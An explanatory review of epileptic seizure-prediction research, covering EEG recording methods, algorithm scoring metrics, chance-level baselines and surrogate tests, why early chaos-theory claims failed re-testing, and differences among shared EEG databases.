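# Why seizure-prediction algorithms often fail on new patients and datasets, and what long prospective studies change

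## How seizure prediction works and how it is scored

Seizure prediction is the attempt to warn people with epilepsy before a seizure begins, usually by detecting changes in the brain's electrical activity that come before it. Researchers have worked on it since the 1970s. Many of their algorithms looked accurate on the recordings used to develop them but did much worse on other recordings, on other patients or in live use. Much of this gap comes from how the algorithms were scored, because even an algorithm that uses no information about the brain can score well if the test is short enough or the warnings are long enough.

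### Epilepsy and the burden of not knowing

A seizure is a brief episode of excessive electrical discharge in a group of brain cells. It can look like a lapse of attention, a muscle jerk or a long convulsion with loss of consciousness, depending on where it starts and how far it spreads. Epilepsy is a condition in which seizures recur without an immediate cause. Around 50 million people have it, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Epilepsy* (2024). Some have less than one seizure a year, and others have several a day.

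Drugs stop seizures in roughly two thirds of patients with epilepsy. *Prognosis of people with focal epilepsy treated with anti-seizure medications (ASMs)* (Barnard, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reviews a long-running Glasgow cohort of 1,795 people, of whom 63.7% had been free of seizures for the last year of follow-up. Half became seizure-free on their first drug, compared with 11.6% of those who went on to a second and 4.4% of those who went on to a third. Because the odds fall so steeply, neurologists call an epilepsy drug-resistant once two suitable drugs, properly taken, have failed. More than 30 drugs are now on the market, but the share of patients who end up with drug-resistant epilepsy has hardly changed.

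Nobody knows exactly why the drugs fail in these people. Tang, Hartz and Bauer (2017), in *Drug-Resistant Epilepsy*, discuss the two most cited ideas: that pumps in the blood-brain barrier keep the drug out of the brain, and that the molecules the drug targets have changed. *The role of efflux transporters and metabolizing enzymes* lists six more, including inflammation and the possibility that some epilepsies are more severe from the start, and concludes that none of the eight explains the failure on its own.

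People whose seizures continue often spend less than 1% of their time having them, according to DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan (2019) in *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy*, but a seizure might start at any other time. In interviews for *User experience of a seizure risk forecasting app*, seven of nine people talked about this uncertainty, and the interviews brought up ordinary situations like swimming, climbing a ladder or holding a baby. In 2016 the Epilepsy Foundation, an American patient organisation, asked over a thousand people what affected them most, and an overwhelming majority picked unpredictability as a top issue. This held whatever the type or frequency of their seizures, according to Dumanis, French and colleagues (2017) in *Seizure Forecasting from Idea to Reality*.

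People agree less on what kind of warning they want. Grzeskowiak and Dumanis (2021), in *Seizure Forecasting*, surveyed 652 patients and caregivers reached through the Foundation's own channels, so the sample was not random. The most popular lead time was "within 24 hours", with only 28% of the votes; 23% wanted notice within 12 hours, 20% wanted hourly warnings and another 20% wanted more than a day. Respondents also tolerated false warnings better than missed seizures. After a warning with no seizure, 65% would probably keep using a device, compared with 52% after a seizure on a day of low forecast risk.

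### Three places to put the electrodes

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the voltages that large groups of brain cells produce together. Scalp EEG uses electrodes on the skin, typically around 20 in standard positions. It needs no surgery, but the skull weakens the signal, and blinks and muscle activity contaminate it. Recordings rarely last longer than a hospital stay of several days. Under-scalp EEG uses a thin electrode that a surgeon places between the skin and the skull. It covers only a small part of the head but can record for months while the person lives at home.

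Intracranial EEG, recorded from electrodes on or inside the brain, gives the cleanest signal but requires an operation through the skull. In hospital, surgeons use it to locate the source of seizures before removing tissue, and these recordings last four weeks at most, according to *Seizure prediction*, a 2018 review by Kuhlmann, Lehnertz and colleagues. A fully implanted system has recorded for up to three years per person. Implanted stimulators, which treat seizures with electrical pulses, have collected data for a decade or longer in some patients, but only in short snippets, according to *Seizure forecasting* (Andrzejak, Zaveri and colleagues, 2023). Much of the early research relied on recordings of at most two weeks per patient, with a handful of seizures in each.

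### From signal to alarm

Prediction algorithms mostly share one design. Costa, Teixeira and Pinto (2024) describe a complete example in *Comparison between epileptic seizure prediction and forecasting based on machine learning*. They built a separate algorithm for each of 40 people with temporal lobe epilepsy, using scalp EEG recorded while a hospital in Freiburg monitored them before possible surgery.

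The software starts with the signal from 19 electrodes, sampled 256 times a second. A neural network first removes noise from blinks, muscles and bad electrode contacts. The software then cuts the recording into five-second windows, 17,280 per day, and computes 59 features for each electrode, or 1,121 per window. A feature is a number that summarises some aspect of the signal, such as its variance or the share of its power between 8 and 13 cycles per second.

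A statistical model called a classifier then sorts each window as preictal (the assumed period before a seizure in which warning signs might appear) or interictal (far from any seizure). It learns the difference from examples labelled by how close they are in time to a seizure. Costa and colleagues counted the last 30 to 60 minutes before a seizure as preictal, choosing the length that worked best for each patient. Nobody has directly observed a preictal state begin, and Andrzejak and colleagues write that researchers still lack a definition of it. If the real change starts three hours before a seizure in one patient and does not exist in another, the classifier is trained on wrong labels for both.

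Training examples were also scarce. Interictal windows outnumbered preictal ones by about a hundred to one, so Costa and colleagues either gave the preictal windows extra weight or discarded most of the interictal ones. More seriously, each classifier had only three seizures to learn from. With 1,121 features, some will differ before all three seizures by chance, and a classifier that relies on them will do well on those seizures and badly on the fourth. The usual defence against this problem, called overfitting, is to keep few features, and Costa and colleagues kept between 3 and 30 for two of their three types of classifier.

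The classifier gives a yes or a no every five seconds, which would produce too many false warnings to be useful to a patient. If it were wrong on just 5% of interictal windows, it would give more than 800 false warnings a day. The algorithm therefore smooths the output with a moving average, the share of recent windows classified as preictal. When this share rises above a threshold (0.7 in this case), the alarm goes off. No further alarm can follow during a set refractory period, which Costa and colleagues made as long as the preictal period.

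To score an alarm, researchers must define when the predicted seizure should start. They do this with two time spans. The prediction horizon is the minimum delay between the alarm and the seizure, which gives the person time to act. Costa and colleagues set it at 10 minutes, long enough to take a fast-acting drug. The occurrence period is the time after the horizon in which the seizure should start. With a 10-minute horizon and a 30-minute occurrence period, an alarm at noon is correct if a seizure starts between 12:10 and 12:40 and false otherwise.

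Some authors combine the delay after an alarm and the occurrence period that follows it into a single "prediction horizon", which changes the results considerably. Schelter, Winterhalder and colleagues (2007), in *Seizure prediction*, give an example with two false alarms a day, a four-hour delay and a two-hour occurrence period. If only the occurrence periods are counted, the patient spends 4 of 24 hours, or 16.7% of the day, waiting for seizures that never come. Including the delays raises this to 50%. Combining the two periods also inflates the sensitivity, because a seizure at any point in the six hours then counts as predicted.

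Seizure prediction is easily confused with detection and forecasting. Seizure detection recognises a seizure that has already begun, which is easier and serves other purposes, such as calling for help. Seizure forecasting gives the probability of a seizure in the coming hour or day, like a rain forecast, without claiming that a particular seizure is on its way. Forecasting and prediction overlap, because a device can turn on a warning light whenever the probability passes a set level. *EEG-Based Seizure Prediction Approaches Within Clinically Relevant Pre-seizure Windows* (Alasade, Gehani and colleagues, 2026) lists confusion between the three tasks as one of the literature's persistent faults.

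### The scores

Sensitivity is the share of seizures that occur while a warning is on. A warning that is on all the time has a sensitivity of 100%, so sensitivity alone doesn't show that an algorithm can predict seizures. It has to be reported with a measure of the burden that the warnings place on the patient.

One such partner is the false alarm rate, the number of false alarms per hour in which a false alarm was possible:

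$$\text{false alarms per hour} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{interictal hours} - \text{false alarms} \times \text{refractory period}}$$

A false-alarm rate that looks low per hour can still add up to many false alarms. The 2022 review *The performance evaluation of the state-of-the-art EEG-based seizure prediction models* cites 0.15 false alarms per hour as a proposed maximum acceptable rate, which is 3.6 a day. At that rate, someone with two seizures a month would get over a hundred false alarms and at most two correct ones each month.

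The rate also leaves out how long each alarm lasts. Time in warning, the share of all recorded time during which the warning is on, accounts for this. In one of the four patients whom Schelter and colleagues studied, a two-hour occurrence period gave a sensitivity of almost 80%, but 15% of the time was spent waiting for seizures that did not come. Halving the occurrence period halved that time, but sensitivity fell by 30%. The studies in the 2022 review used occurrence periods from 10 minutes to two hours, so ranking them by sensitivity would be a poor way to identify the best algorithm.

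The share of seizures an algorithm catches depends on the scoring rules, even when the EEG and the classifier stay the same. Costa and colleagues scored the same smoothed output under two sets of rules. Their simplest classifier caught 13% of seizures under the prediction rules and 28% under the forecasting rules, which counted a seizure as caught if the output was above the same 0.7 threshold at any point in the occurrence period. Under the prediction rules, an alarm that came too early counted as false and also blocked the next one, and the forecasting rules removed that penalty. Costa and colleagues take the difference as a reason to prefer forecasting for warning devices. That may be right on practical grounds, but the classifier's output contained no more information about the brain in the second case.

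AUC, the area under the curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen preictal window gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen interictal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This makes it useful for comparing classifiers, but it does not reflect how rare seizures are. A classifier that flags 80% of preictal windows and 20% of interictal ones would have a respectable AUC. If 1% of all windows are preictal, though, only about 4% of the windows it flags would be preictal.

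For probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for a seizure, 0 for none):

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better, but how low is good depends on how often seizures occur. Take a person who has seizures on 10% of days. A forecast of 10% every single day, which contains no information about any particular day, scores 0.09. The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing the forecast with a benchmark:

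$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{\text{BS}_{\text{benchmark}}}$$

A skill score of zero means the forecast is no better than the benchmark, and a negative score means it is worse. If an algorithm forecasts a 28% chance of a seizure on a quarter of the days and 4% on the rest, and seizures occur at exactly those rates, its Brier score is 0.079 and its skill score against the constant forecast is 0.12. That skill score looks small, but the forecast can still be useful because it tells the patient that some days carry seven times the risk of others.

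An algorithm's skill score depends on how good the benchmark forecast is. The benchmark can be the constant average rate, randomly shuffled copies of the algorithm's forecasts, or a moving-average forecast, which repeats the patient's recent seizure rate. Shuffled copies are the weakest benchmark because they overstate the risk whenever the algorithm does. The simplest classifier of Costa and colleagues had an average Brier score of 0.19 and a skill score of 0.01 against shuffled copies, so it performed about as well as they did. The test recordings held 104 seizures in 1,595 hours, with at most one preictal hour before each, so at most about 6.5% of the hours were preictal. A constant forecast of 6.5% would have scored about 0.06 on the pooled recordings, far better than 0.19. The classifier had been trained as if preictal and interictal windows were equally common, and its outputs were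 much too high to serve as probabilities.

### The chance predictor

A warning light that comes on at random for 30% of the time will be on during about 30% of seizures. A real algorithm has to achieve higher sensitivity than this chance predictor while spending the same proportion of time in warning. An algorithm with 75% sensitivity at 30% time in warning seems to do so easily, but if it was tested on only a few seizures, the difference could be due to chance.

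If each seizure independently has probability *ρ* of falling in a random warning, the number caught follows the binomial distribution. The probability of catching at least *n* out of *N* by luck is then, in the form that *Scale Invariance Properties of Intracerebral EEG Improve Seizure Prediction* uses,

$$p = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{N}{k}\rho^k(1-\rho)^{N-k}$$

If the algorithm caught 6 of 8 seizures with *ρ* = 0.3, the chance of exactly six hits by luck is 28 × 0.3⁶ × 0.7², or 1.0%. Seven or eight hits add another 0.1%, so the total is about 1%. If it caught 3 of 4, the sensitivity is still 75%, but the chance of exactly three hits by luck is 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7, or 7.6%. Four hits add 0.8%, so the total is about 8%. By the customary 5% limit, only the first result counts as evidence.

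Real alarms last for a while and can overlap, and in 2008 Snyder and colleagues worked out the chance predictor for that situation. According to DiLorenzo and colleagues, the problem was that researchers could freely choose the length of the prediction window. With a long enough window and frequent enough seizures, any algorithm approaches 100% sensitivity. Snyder and colleagues modeled the random alarms as a Poisson process, in which alarms arrive at a constant average rate, independently of earlier ones. They proposed scoring an algorithm by its sensitivity minus that of the random process when both spend the same amount of time in warning.

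If alarms arrive at random at rate *λ* and each keeps the warning light on for a time *w*, the light is off only when no alarm has come in the last *w*, which has probability e^(−*λw*). Time in warning is therefore *ρ* = 1 − e^(−*λw*). For one-hour warnings that cover 30% of the time, *λ* is 0.36 alarms per hour. A prediction horizon lowers the chance sensitivity a little, because a seizure that follows too soon after the first alarm no longer counts. With the formula in *Patient Specific Seizure Prediction System Using Hilbert Spectrum and Bayesian Networks Classifiers*, a 10-minute horizon within that hour lowers it from 30% to 26%.

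All this assumes that seizures are independent, but many people have them in clusters, so a warning that happens to be on for the first seizure may be credited with predicting several. Researchers therefore tend to count only lead seizures, those that follow a set number of seizure-free hours. They have not agreed on that number. *Forecasting Seizures in Dogs with Naturally Occurring Epilepsy* used four hours, and Costa and colleagues used four and a half. The NeuroVista trial, the first prospective test of an implanted warning system in people, used eight.

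An alternative to the formula is a surrogate test, in which researchers shuffle the seizure times (or the forecasts) many times and count how often the shuffled data give as good a result as the real data. This is more flexible, but it is only valid if the right quantities are compared. Costa and colleagues shuffled the seizure times 30 times and then tested whether the *average* shuffled sensitivity was below the real one. Suppose a patient has one test seizure, the warning is on 13% of the time, and it catches the seizure. A random warning would do as well 13% of the time, so the hit is not statistically significant. But the average over 30 shuffles would be around 0.13, well below the real value of 1, and the difference would be significant by their test. Their patients had an average of 2.6 test seizures each, so the number who beat chance by this test under the forecasting rules, 15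 of 40, is probably too high.

A predictor can do better than chance and still be uninteresting. If all of a person's seizures come between midnight and 7 a.m., a warning light on a timer, on for those seven hours every night, would catch every seizure while in warning 29% of the time, with no electrodes. It would do far better than the Poisson predictor. Kuhlmann and colleagues mention that the random predictor can take a person's daily pattern into account, which would deal with this case. Andrzejak and colleagues go further and argue that there can be no single definition of chance. They want researchers to state exactly which random process they are testing against, and to reject several different ones before claiming that an algorithm works.

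### One patient, three kinds of test

Tests of the same algorithm can also vary widely in difficulty. For example, a hypothetical patient, Ruth, has two seizures a month, evenly spread. An electrode under her scalp has recorded for ten months, capturing 20 seizures.

In a retrospective evaluation, the developers have all ten months of data, with the seizure times marked. They try out features, occurrence periods and thresholds. To make the test fair, they leave out one seizure at a time, train on the other 19 and test on the one left out. They catch 18 of 20 at 20% time in warning. This is much too good to be chance, but Ruth would not have experienced the same performance. The algorithm that "predicted" her seizure in month two was trained on months three to ten, and the developers picked the threshold because it worked on these 20 seizures. Kuhlmann and colleagues observed more generally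 that algorithms tested on short or hand-picked stretches of data tended to show higher sensitivity and fewer false alarms than algorithms tested on larger sets.

A pseudo-prospective evaluation uses recorded data in chronological order. The developers train the algorithm on months one to six, which contain 12 seizures, then freeze it and replay months seven to ten as though the data were arriving live. Every step has to be causal, which means that it uses only data available at the time of the forecast. This is easy to get wrong. For example, rescaling a feature by its average over the whole recording uses future data. Suppose the frozen algorithm catches 6 of the 8 remaining seizures with 30% of the time spent in warning. The probability of catching at least that many by chance is about 1%.

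That 1% applies to a single attempt, but developers who are disappointed with the result can change the algorithm and test it again on the same recording. If they try 20 unrelated versions with no predictive power, the probability that at least one reaches 6 of 8 is about 20%. Real versions resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but only the team knows how many versions it tried. Other teams may also use the same recording. For this reason, Kuhlmann and colleagues hold that stored databases can help select algorithms for a trial but can never replace the trial. Most published work doesn't even test algorithms thoroughly on stored recordings. In the 17 studies of public scalp recordings that Alasade and colleagues reviewed, tests within the same patients were frequent and tests on outside data were limited.

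In a prospective evaluation, the developers fix the algorithm at the end of month ten and test it only on recordings made after that, so they cannot tune it to the seizures in the test. The test also includes events that a replay leaves out. Ruth's doctor may change her drugs, the electrode may lose contact for a weekend, and her EEG may drift from what it was in the training months. If she sees the warnings, she may act on them, perhaps by taking a drug that prevents the predicted seizure.

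A prospective test is also slow. After two months Ruth has had four seizures, and the algorithm has caught three of them while spending 30% of the time in warning. Its sensitivity is the same as in the replay, but random warnings covering the same share of time would have an 8% chance of catching at least three. The developers need four months to record eight seizures, and they have to set that length beforehand, because stopping when the count looks good would let them select a favorable result, which the prospective design is meant to prevent. For someone with one seizure every two months, recording eight seizures takes sixteen months.

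## The early claims from chaos theory and why later tests did not confirm them

Litt and Echauz (2002), in *Prediction of epileptic seizures*, found no controlled prospective study of seizure prediction in any peer-reviewed journal, and almost all the published work was retrospective. They still described strong evidence, from several methods, that seizures in temporal lobe epilepsy could be predicted at least 20 minutes ahead. Many of those methods came from nonlinear dynamics, the mathematics popularly known as chaos theory, which researchers had begun applying to epilepsy in the late 1980s.

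An older project had already achieved good results on development data without producing a working device. In 1970 Viglione and colleagues trained a pattern-recognition system on seven seizures from five patients. It separated preictal from other EEG with 90% accuracy, but they measured this on the same recordings they had used for training. The warning device that followed gave too many false alarms, and the project stopped in the mid-1970s, partly because the computers of the day limited further training.

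### What the measures computed

A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but small differences in its state grow so quickly that its behavior looks random. Researchers hoped that the brain might be such a system and that its dynamics would change measurably before a seizure. Nobody can measure every variable in a brain, but according to a theorem by the mathematician Takens, successive values of a single signal are enough to reconstruct the dynamics of the whole system if the system follows fixed rules and the data are clean. An EEG may satisfy neither condition.

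To reconstruct the dynamics, the software groups neighboring values of the signal into points. In Litt and Echauz's example, the voltages 2, 0, −1, 4 and 2 become the points (2, 0, −1), (0, −1, 4) and (−1, 4, 2). The points are then joined in order to form a path through space. A regular rhythm produces a loop, and an irregular signal produces something like a tangled ball of string. Most EEG studies used seven to ten values per point instead of three.

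The correlation dimension measures how tangled the path is. The software counts the share of all pairs of points that lie closer together than some distance *r*, which gives the correlation sum *C(r)*, and then finds how fast this share grows with *r*:

$$D_2 = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{d \log C(r)}{d \log r}$$

Doubling *r* doubles the number of close pairs if the points lie along a line, which gives a dimension of 1, and quadruples it if they fill a surface, which gives a dimension of 2. Real recordings are too short and noisy for the limit to exist, so Klaus Lehnertz and Christian Elger in Bonn used an "effective" dimension, computed by a fixed procedure.

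The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast two neighboring stretches of the path move apart. If the exponent is *L* bits per second, a small distance grows by a factor of 2^(*Lt*) in *t* seconds, so at 5 bits per second it doubles five times every second. A lower exponent means a more orderly signal. Leonidas Iasemidis, Chris Sackellares and colleagues computed the exponent at several electrodes and looked for electrodes whose exponents converged, which they treated as a sign that the seizure focus was synchronizing other parts of the brain with itself.

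A group in Paris around Michel Le Van Quyen and Francisco Varela compared the EEG with an earlier sample of itself. Their similarity index uses the time intervals between successive upward crossings of zero voltage. The software groups these intervals into points and counts how often points from the current window lie close to points from a five-minute reference period far from any seizure:

$$\gamma = \frac{C(\text{reference}, \text{now})}{\sqrt{C(\text{reference}, \text{reference})\; C(\text{now}, \text{now})}}$$

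The index is close to 1 while the dynamics stay the same and drops when they change. Falling asleep also changes the EEG, so a drop does not necessarily mean that a seizure is coming.

Accumulated energy, which Brian Litt and colleagues introduced in 2001, is much simpler. The energy of a short window is the average of its squared voltages, and the software keeps a running total of these energies, which rises faster when the signal is stronger. Energy also rises during sleep, so the method relied on comparing recordings from the same state, either asleep or awake.

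It was reasonable to expect these measures to change before a seizure. During a seizure, large groups of cells fire together and the EEG becomes rhythmic. If the cells synchronize gradually, the signal should become more regular beforehand, and both the dimension and the Lyapunov exponent should drop. Litt and Echauz also cite evidence that did not depend on chaos theory. In one study, blood flow in the epileptic temporal lobe rose 10 minutes before seizures began, and more than half of 562 interviewed patients reported a warning sign or early symptom. But we can't tell from any of this how often the same changes occur without a seizure.

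### What the first studies reported

*Comparison of three nonlinear seizure prediction methods* (Maiwald, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2004) compiled the results of 14 studies published between 1998 and 2003. The table below includes six of them. The interictal hours are the hours of recording available for counting false alarms.

| Study | Measure | Patients | Seizures | Interictal hours | Average lead time | Sensitivity |
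|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehnertz and Elger, 1998 | Correlation dimension | 16 | 16 | 5.2–34.7 | 11.5 min | 94% |
| Martinerie and colleagues, 1998 | Correlation density | 11 | 19 | 0 | 2.6 min | 89% |
| Iasemidis and colleagues, 2001 | Lyapunov exponent | 5 | 58 | 0 | 49.1 min | 91% |
| Le Van Quyen and colleagues, 2001 | Similarity index, scalp EEG | 23 | 26 | 0 | 7 min | 96% |
| Lehnertz and colleagues, 2001 | Correlation dimension | 59 | 95 | At least 115 | 19 min | 47% |
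| De Clercq and colleagues, 2002 | Similarity index and correlation dimension, scalp EEG | 12 | 12 | 0 | None | 0% |

Seven of the 14 studies had no interictal recordings. Le Van Quyen and colleagues, for example, predicted 25 of 26 seizures (96%), but their recordings covered only the 60 minutes before each one, as Toma reported in *Anticipation of epileptic seizures*. The study therefore could not have shown whether the index also fell when no seizure was approaching. De Clercq and colleagues, who also used scalp EEG, predicted none of 12 seizures.

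The study by Martinerie and colleagues, also from Paris, had the same gap. Relias Media's *Epileptic Seizures Can be Anticipated by Non-Linear Analysis* reports an abrupt decline in correlation density two to six minutes before 17 of 19 seizures. It suggests that the misses may have occurred because the interictal signal contained hidden seizure activity or because the transition was too slow to produce a decline. Either reason could be used to excuse any miss. The 17 successes could also have a simpler explanation. Correlation density is the share of pairs of points that lie within a fixed distance of each other, so it falls whenever larger voltage swings push the points apart. An ordinary measure of variance would detect those swings without any chaos theory.

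Lehnertz and Elger had interictal recordings, and their method predicted 15 of 16 seizures, one per patient, with no false alarms. When the Bonn group extended the work to 59 patients and 95 seizures, sensitivity fell to 47%, still with no false alarms.

Litt and colleagues studied five patients and reported that accumulated energy correctly classified about 90% of 50-minute preictal periods and 88% of interictal ones. Even if these figures held up in live use, the method would misclassify three or four interictal periods a day. But Maiwald and colleagues pointed out that it could not run live, because it requires the seizure's start time. The running total begins at zero at the start of each period, and nobody can start a period 50 minutes before a seizure without knowing when the seizure will come.

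The group around Iasemidis and Sackellares made the boldest claim in 2005, writing that their method could predict the next seizure 92.3% of the time, about 91 minutes before it began, with one false warning every 8.27 hours. A long warning window alone would not explain this result. If we assume each warning counted for three hours, random warnings at the false-warning rate would catch only about 30% of seizures. However, the data came from two patients, and DiLorenzo and colleagues, who developed a rival system, say nobody else has reproduced the result.

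### Longer recordings

Mormann, Kreuz and colleagues (2003) noted in *On the predictability of seizures* that most of the studies claiming to detect a preictal state used short, selected recordings. Maiwald and colleagues therefore re-tested three of the methods on intracranial recordings from 21 patients in Freiburg. The recordings included 88 seizures and 509 interictal hours, with at least 24 interictal hours for every patient so that the algorithms would be tested during sleep, meals and other hospital routines. Lehnertz supplied reference data so that Maiwald's team could check that they had programmed his method correctly.

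They replaced accumulated energy with its latest increase, which can be calculated live and is the signal's current strength smoothed over 90 seconds. For each patient, they then adjusted the alarm threshold to give a set number of false alarms and counted how many seizures each method caught with a 30-minute occurrence period. At between 1 and 3.6 false alarms a day, the similarity index caught 21% to 42% of seizures, the energy method 18% to 31% and the correlation dimension 13% to 30%.

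These results are poor but better than chance. Random alarms at 3.6 a day would have caught about 7% of the seizures, and Maiwald and colleagues concluded that the EEG before a seizure contains some predictive information. But as the occurrence period grew beyond 36 minutes, the similarity index gained sensitivity more slowly than random alarms did, so the extra seizures it caught were not evidence of prediction.

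The correlation dimension did far worse under its original rule. Lehnertz and Elger had counted a drop as predictive only if it led directly into the seizure and was larger and longer than any drop in the interictal recording. This rule guarantees no false alarms, since the interictal recording itself sets the limit. In the Freiburg recordings, such a drop preceded only one of the 88 seizures.

Under this rule, the chance of a false success depends heavily on the length of the interictal recording. If drops before seizures are no different from any others, the 50 minutes before a seizure are as likely as any other 50 minutes to contain the deepest drop. With 100 minutes of interictal recording, they contain it by chance for one seizure in three. With 24 hours, they do so for about one in 30, or three of 88 seizures, and for fewer still if the drop must also be the longest. One success in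 88 is therefore no sign of prediction. Short recordings made the test much easier to pass, but they can't explain all of the original 94%, since chance would produce only a third even with 100 minutes.

Other groups reached similar conclusions. Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues (2009), in *Seizure prediction: Any better than chance?*, list eight re-tests from 2003 to 2005 and conclude that these algorithms performed far too poorly for clinical use.

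### Choosing the settings after seeing the seizures

Another problem, besides short recordings, was that developers in a retrospective study can tune a method on the same seizures they use to score it. They can adjust settings such as which electrode to use, how low the measure must fall and how long before the seizure a fall still counts. Kuhlmann and colleagues give such in-sample testing as a likely reason why algorithms look better on small data sets.

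Suppose that a method has no predictive power and that its developers try ten electrodes with five thresholds each, or 50 settings. Each setting has a 5% chance of passing a test at the customary limit. If the settings are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

Neighboring electrodes and thresholds give similar results, so the 50 settings might amount to only ten independent ones. Even then, the chance of a false success would be 40%.

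The usual correction divides the 5% limit by the number of settings, which brings the total risk of a false positive back to about 5%. For 50 settings, the limit becomes 0.1%. The early data sets were too small for this correction. If warnings cover 30% of the time, the probability of catching all four of a patient's seizures by luck is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, so even a perfect score would fail. To pass, a patient would need at least six seizures, all of them caught. None of the 21 patients in the Freiburg re-test had more than five.

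Tuning an algorithm separately for each patient also inflates its average sensitivity. Suppose each patient has four seizures, and a useless method keeps the warning on 30% of the time. Its expected sensitivity is 30%. If the developers pick the best of ten independent electrodes for each patient, the expected sensitivity rises to 66%, however many patients they include. It returns to 30% when they test the chosen electrodes on new recordings.

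Lehnertz saw the same habit return with later methods. In *Seizure prediction – is the future multimodal?* he criticized blindly applying many analysis techniques, with the remark "try sufficiently many and one will be significant".

### Testing against false seizure times

Andrzejak, Kreuz and colleagues (2003) introduced the surrogate test to seizure prediction in *Put your seizure prediction statistics to the test*. They noted that none of the prediction studies had tested performance against the null hypothesis that no preictal (pre-seizure) state exists. In their test, a computer replaces the real seizure times with random times from the recording between seizures, keeping the number of seizures and the distribution of the intervals between them. It then scores the prediction method on these false times, called seizure-time surrogates.

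They tried this on intracranial recordings from patients with temporal lobe epilepsy, using 19 sets of false times. With 19 false sets and one real set, the real seizure times have a 1 in 20 chance of getting the highest score if nothing distinguishes them from the false ones, which matches the 5% limit. The method scored well on the real times, but that score was well within the range of its scores on the false times. Without the false times for comparison, it would have looked like evidence of a preictal state.

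The test can also correct for tuning if the developers repeat all of the tuning for each set of false times. If they choose the best electrode for the real seizures, they have to choose the best one again for each false set. Otherwise the real times have an unfair advantage, and a result that came from the choice of electrode will pass the test.

Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues described the test's limits in 2009. It assumes that the prediction method behaves the same way throughout the recording and that seizures do not affect it, but the EEG often changes after a seizure. It also requires enough seizures to shuffle. Four seizures have three intervals between them, which can be arranged in only six orders. One is the original order, which leaves five surrogates, and the test requires 19. To avoid these problems, Andrzejak and colleagues proposed shuffling the alarms instead of the seizures.

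This matters for the better-than-chance results in Freiburg, which came from a comparison with random alarms at a constant average rate. If the similarity index merely fell during sleep, it would outperform those alarms in any patient whose seizures mostly happen at night, and so would an alarm set to go off every night. Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues left open whether seizures are partly predictable or the algorithms had not yet been tested against the right null hypothesis.

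### The 2007 review

Mormann, Andrzejak and colleagues (2007), in *Seizure prediction: the long and winding road*, reviewed the literature since the 1970s. Most studies from the 1990s and the turn of the millennium had reported promising results, but later evaluations could not reproduce them. The review found that the literature allowed "no definite conclusion as to whether seizures are predictable by prospective algorithms", so the evidence did not show that seizures are unpredictable either.

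The review also proposed guidelines for testing algorithms. Researchers should use continuous, unselected recordings that last several days. They should report sensitivity together with the prediction horizon and the share of time spent under false warnings, and use a random predictor or a surrogate test to show that the result is better than chance. If they tune an algorithm on one set of data, they should test it on another. The early claims in the table would all have failed at least one of these requirements, and most would have failed several. The guidelines did not lead to a working algorithm. In the first two open contests, in 2007 and 2009, no entrant did better than chance.

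Elger and Lehnertz, who had made the 1998 claim, also co-wrote the surrogate test paper and the 2007 review, so some of the strongest criticism came from researchers whose own results were in question. The Paris group held its position longer. *Anticipating epileptic seizures*, its 2005 review, discussed limitations and open questions but still held that changes in neural activity identify a preictal state several minutes before a seizure.

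The idea that the brain approaches a seizure gradually returned in other forms, including the common hypothesis that characteristic changes in brain waves appear before the brain crosses a tipping point. Researchers at the University of Bonn later tested this hypothesis and concluded that these changes probably can't predict seizures, according to the German science news service idw.

Kuhlmann and colleagues, again including Lehnertz, defend the early studies. They argue that the researchers had little data and computing power, and that the work laid the foundations for the later trial of an implanted device. This is a fair defense of the short recordings. Litt and Echauz had asked in 2002 for large shared archives and prospective trials, and a single patient's intracranial recording took up many gigabytes, which was a lot at the time. The defense is weaker for the missing controls, because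 shuffling seizure times takes very little computing, and a few interictal hours from the same hospital stay would have shown whether the similarity index also fell when no seizure followed.

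## Hospital recordings: the same methods on different databases

Under the 2007 guidelines, recordings should be continuous, unselected and several days long. Few research groups can make such recordings themselves, so most use a handful of shared collections. These collections differ so much that an algorithm can look far better on one than on another without being any better at recognizing a coming seizure. In *On the performance of seizure prediction machine learning methods across different databases*, Andrade, Teixeira and Pinto (2024) ran nearly the same algorithm on four of them. It recognized between 42% and 75% of preictal windows, depending on the collection, but its AUC was close to chance on all four.

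### Five collections

| Collection | Subjects | Electrodes | Amount of data | Continuous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freiburg | 21 patients | Intracranial | 88 seizures, 509 interictal hours | No, gaps between preictal and interictal parts |
| EPILEPSIAE | 285 patients | Scalp in 219, intracranial in 66 | 2,860 seizures, nearly 50,000 hours | Yes, about a week per patient |
| CHB-MIT | 24 cases, mostly children | Scalp | 182 seizures in 23 of the cases | Mostly, as files in time order |
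| American Epilepsy Society contest | 5 dogs, 2 people | Intracranial | 51 seizures, 628 hours | No, 10-minute clips without times |
| Epilepsy Ecosystem | 3 patients | Intracranial | 935 hours | No, 10-minute clips without times |

Maiwald and colleagues re-tested the chaos-theory methods on the Freiburg collection. EPILEPSIAE, the European Epilepsy Database, pools recordings from hospitals in Freiburg, Paris and Coimbra. The table's figures for EPILEPSIAE come from *Circular mixture model-based characterization of time-of-day seizure patterns during presurgical monitoring* (Costa, Dümpelmann and Teixeira, 2026). According to *Weak self-supervised learning for seizure forecasting*, outsiders can get its scalp recordings for only 30 patients, for a fee.

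Of the 17 scalp studies that Alasade and colleagues reviewed, 13 used CHB-MIT, a free database from Boston Children's Hospital and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It is poorly suited to testing an algorithm forward in time. Andrade and colleagues required at least four seizures per patient, 4.5 hours or more apart, and only nine of the 24 cases qualified. They dropped three of those nine because of electrode changes or too little data.

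The last two collections include data from long recordings made outside the hospital with implants, but the organizers released only short clips. Epilepsy Ecosystem is also a hard test because its three patients had the worst results in the NeuroVista trial.

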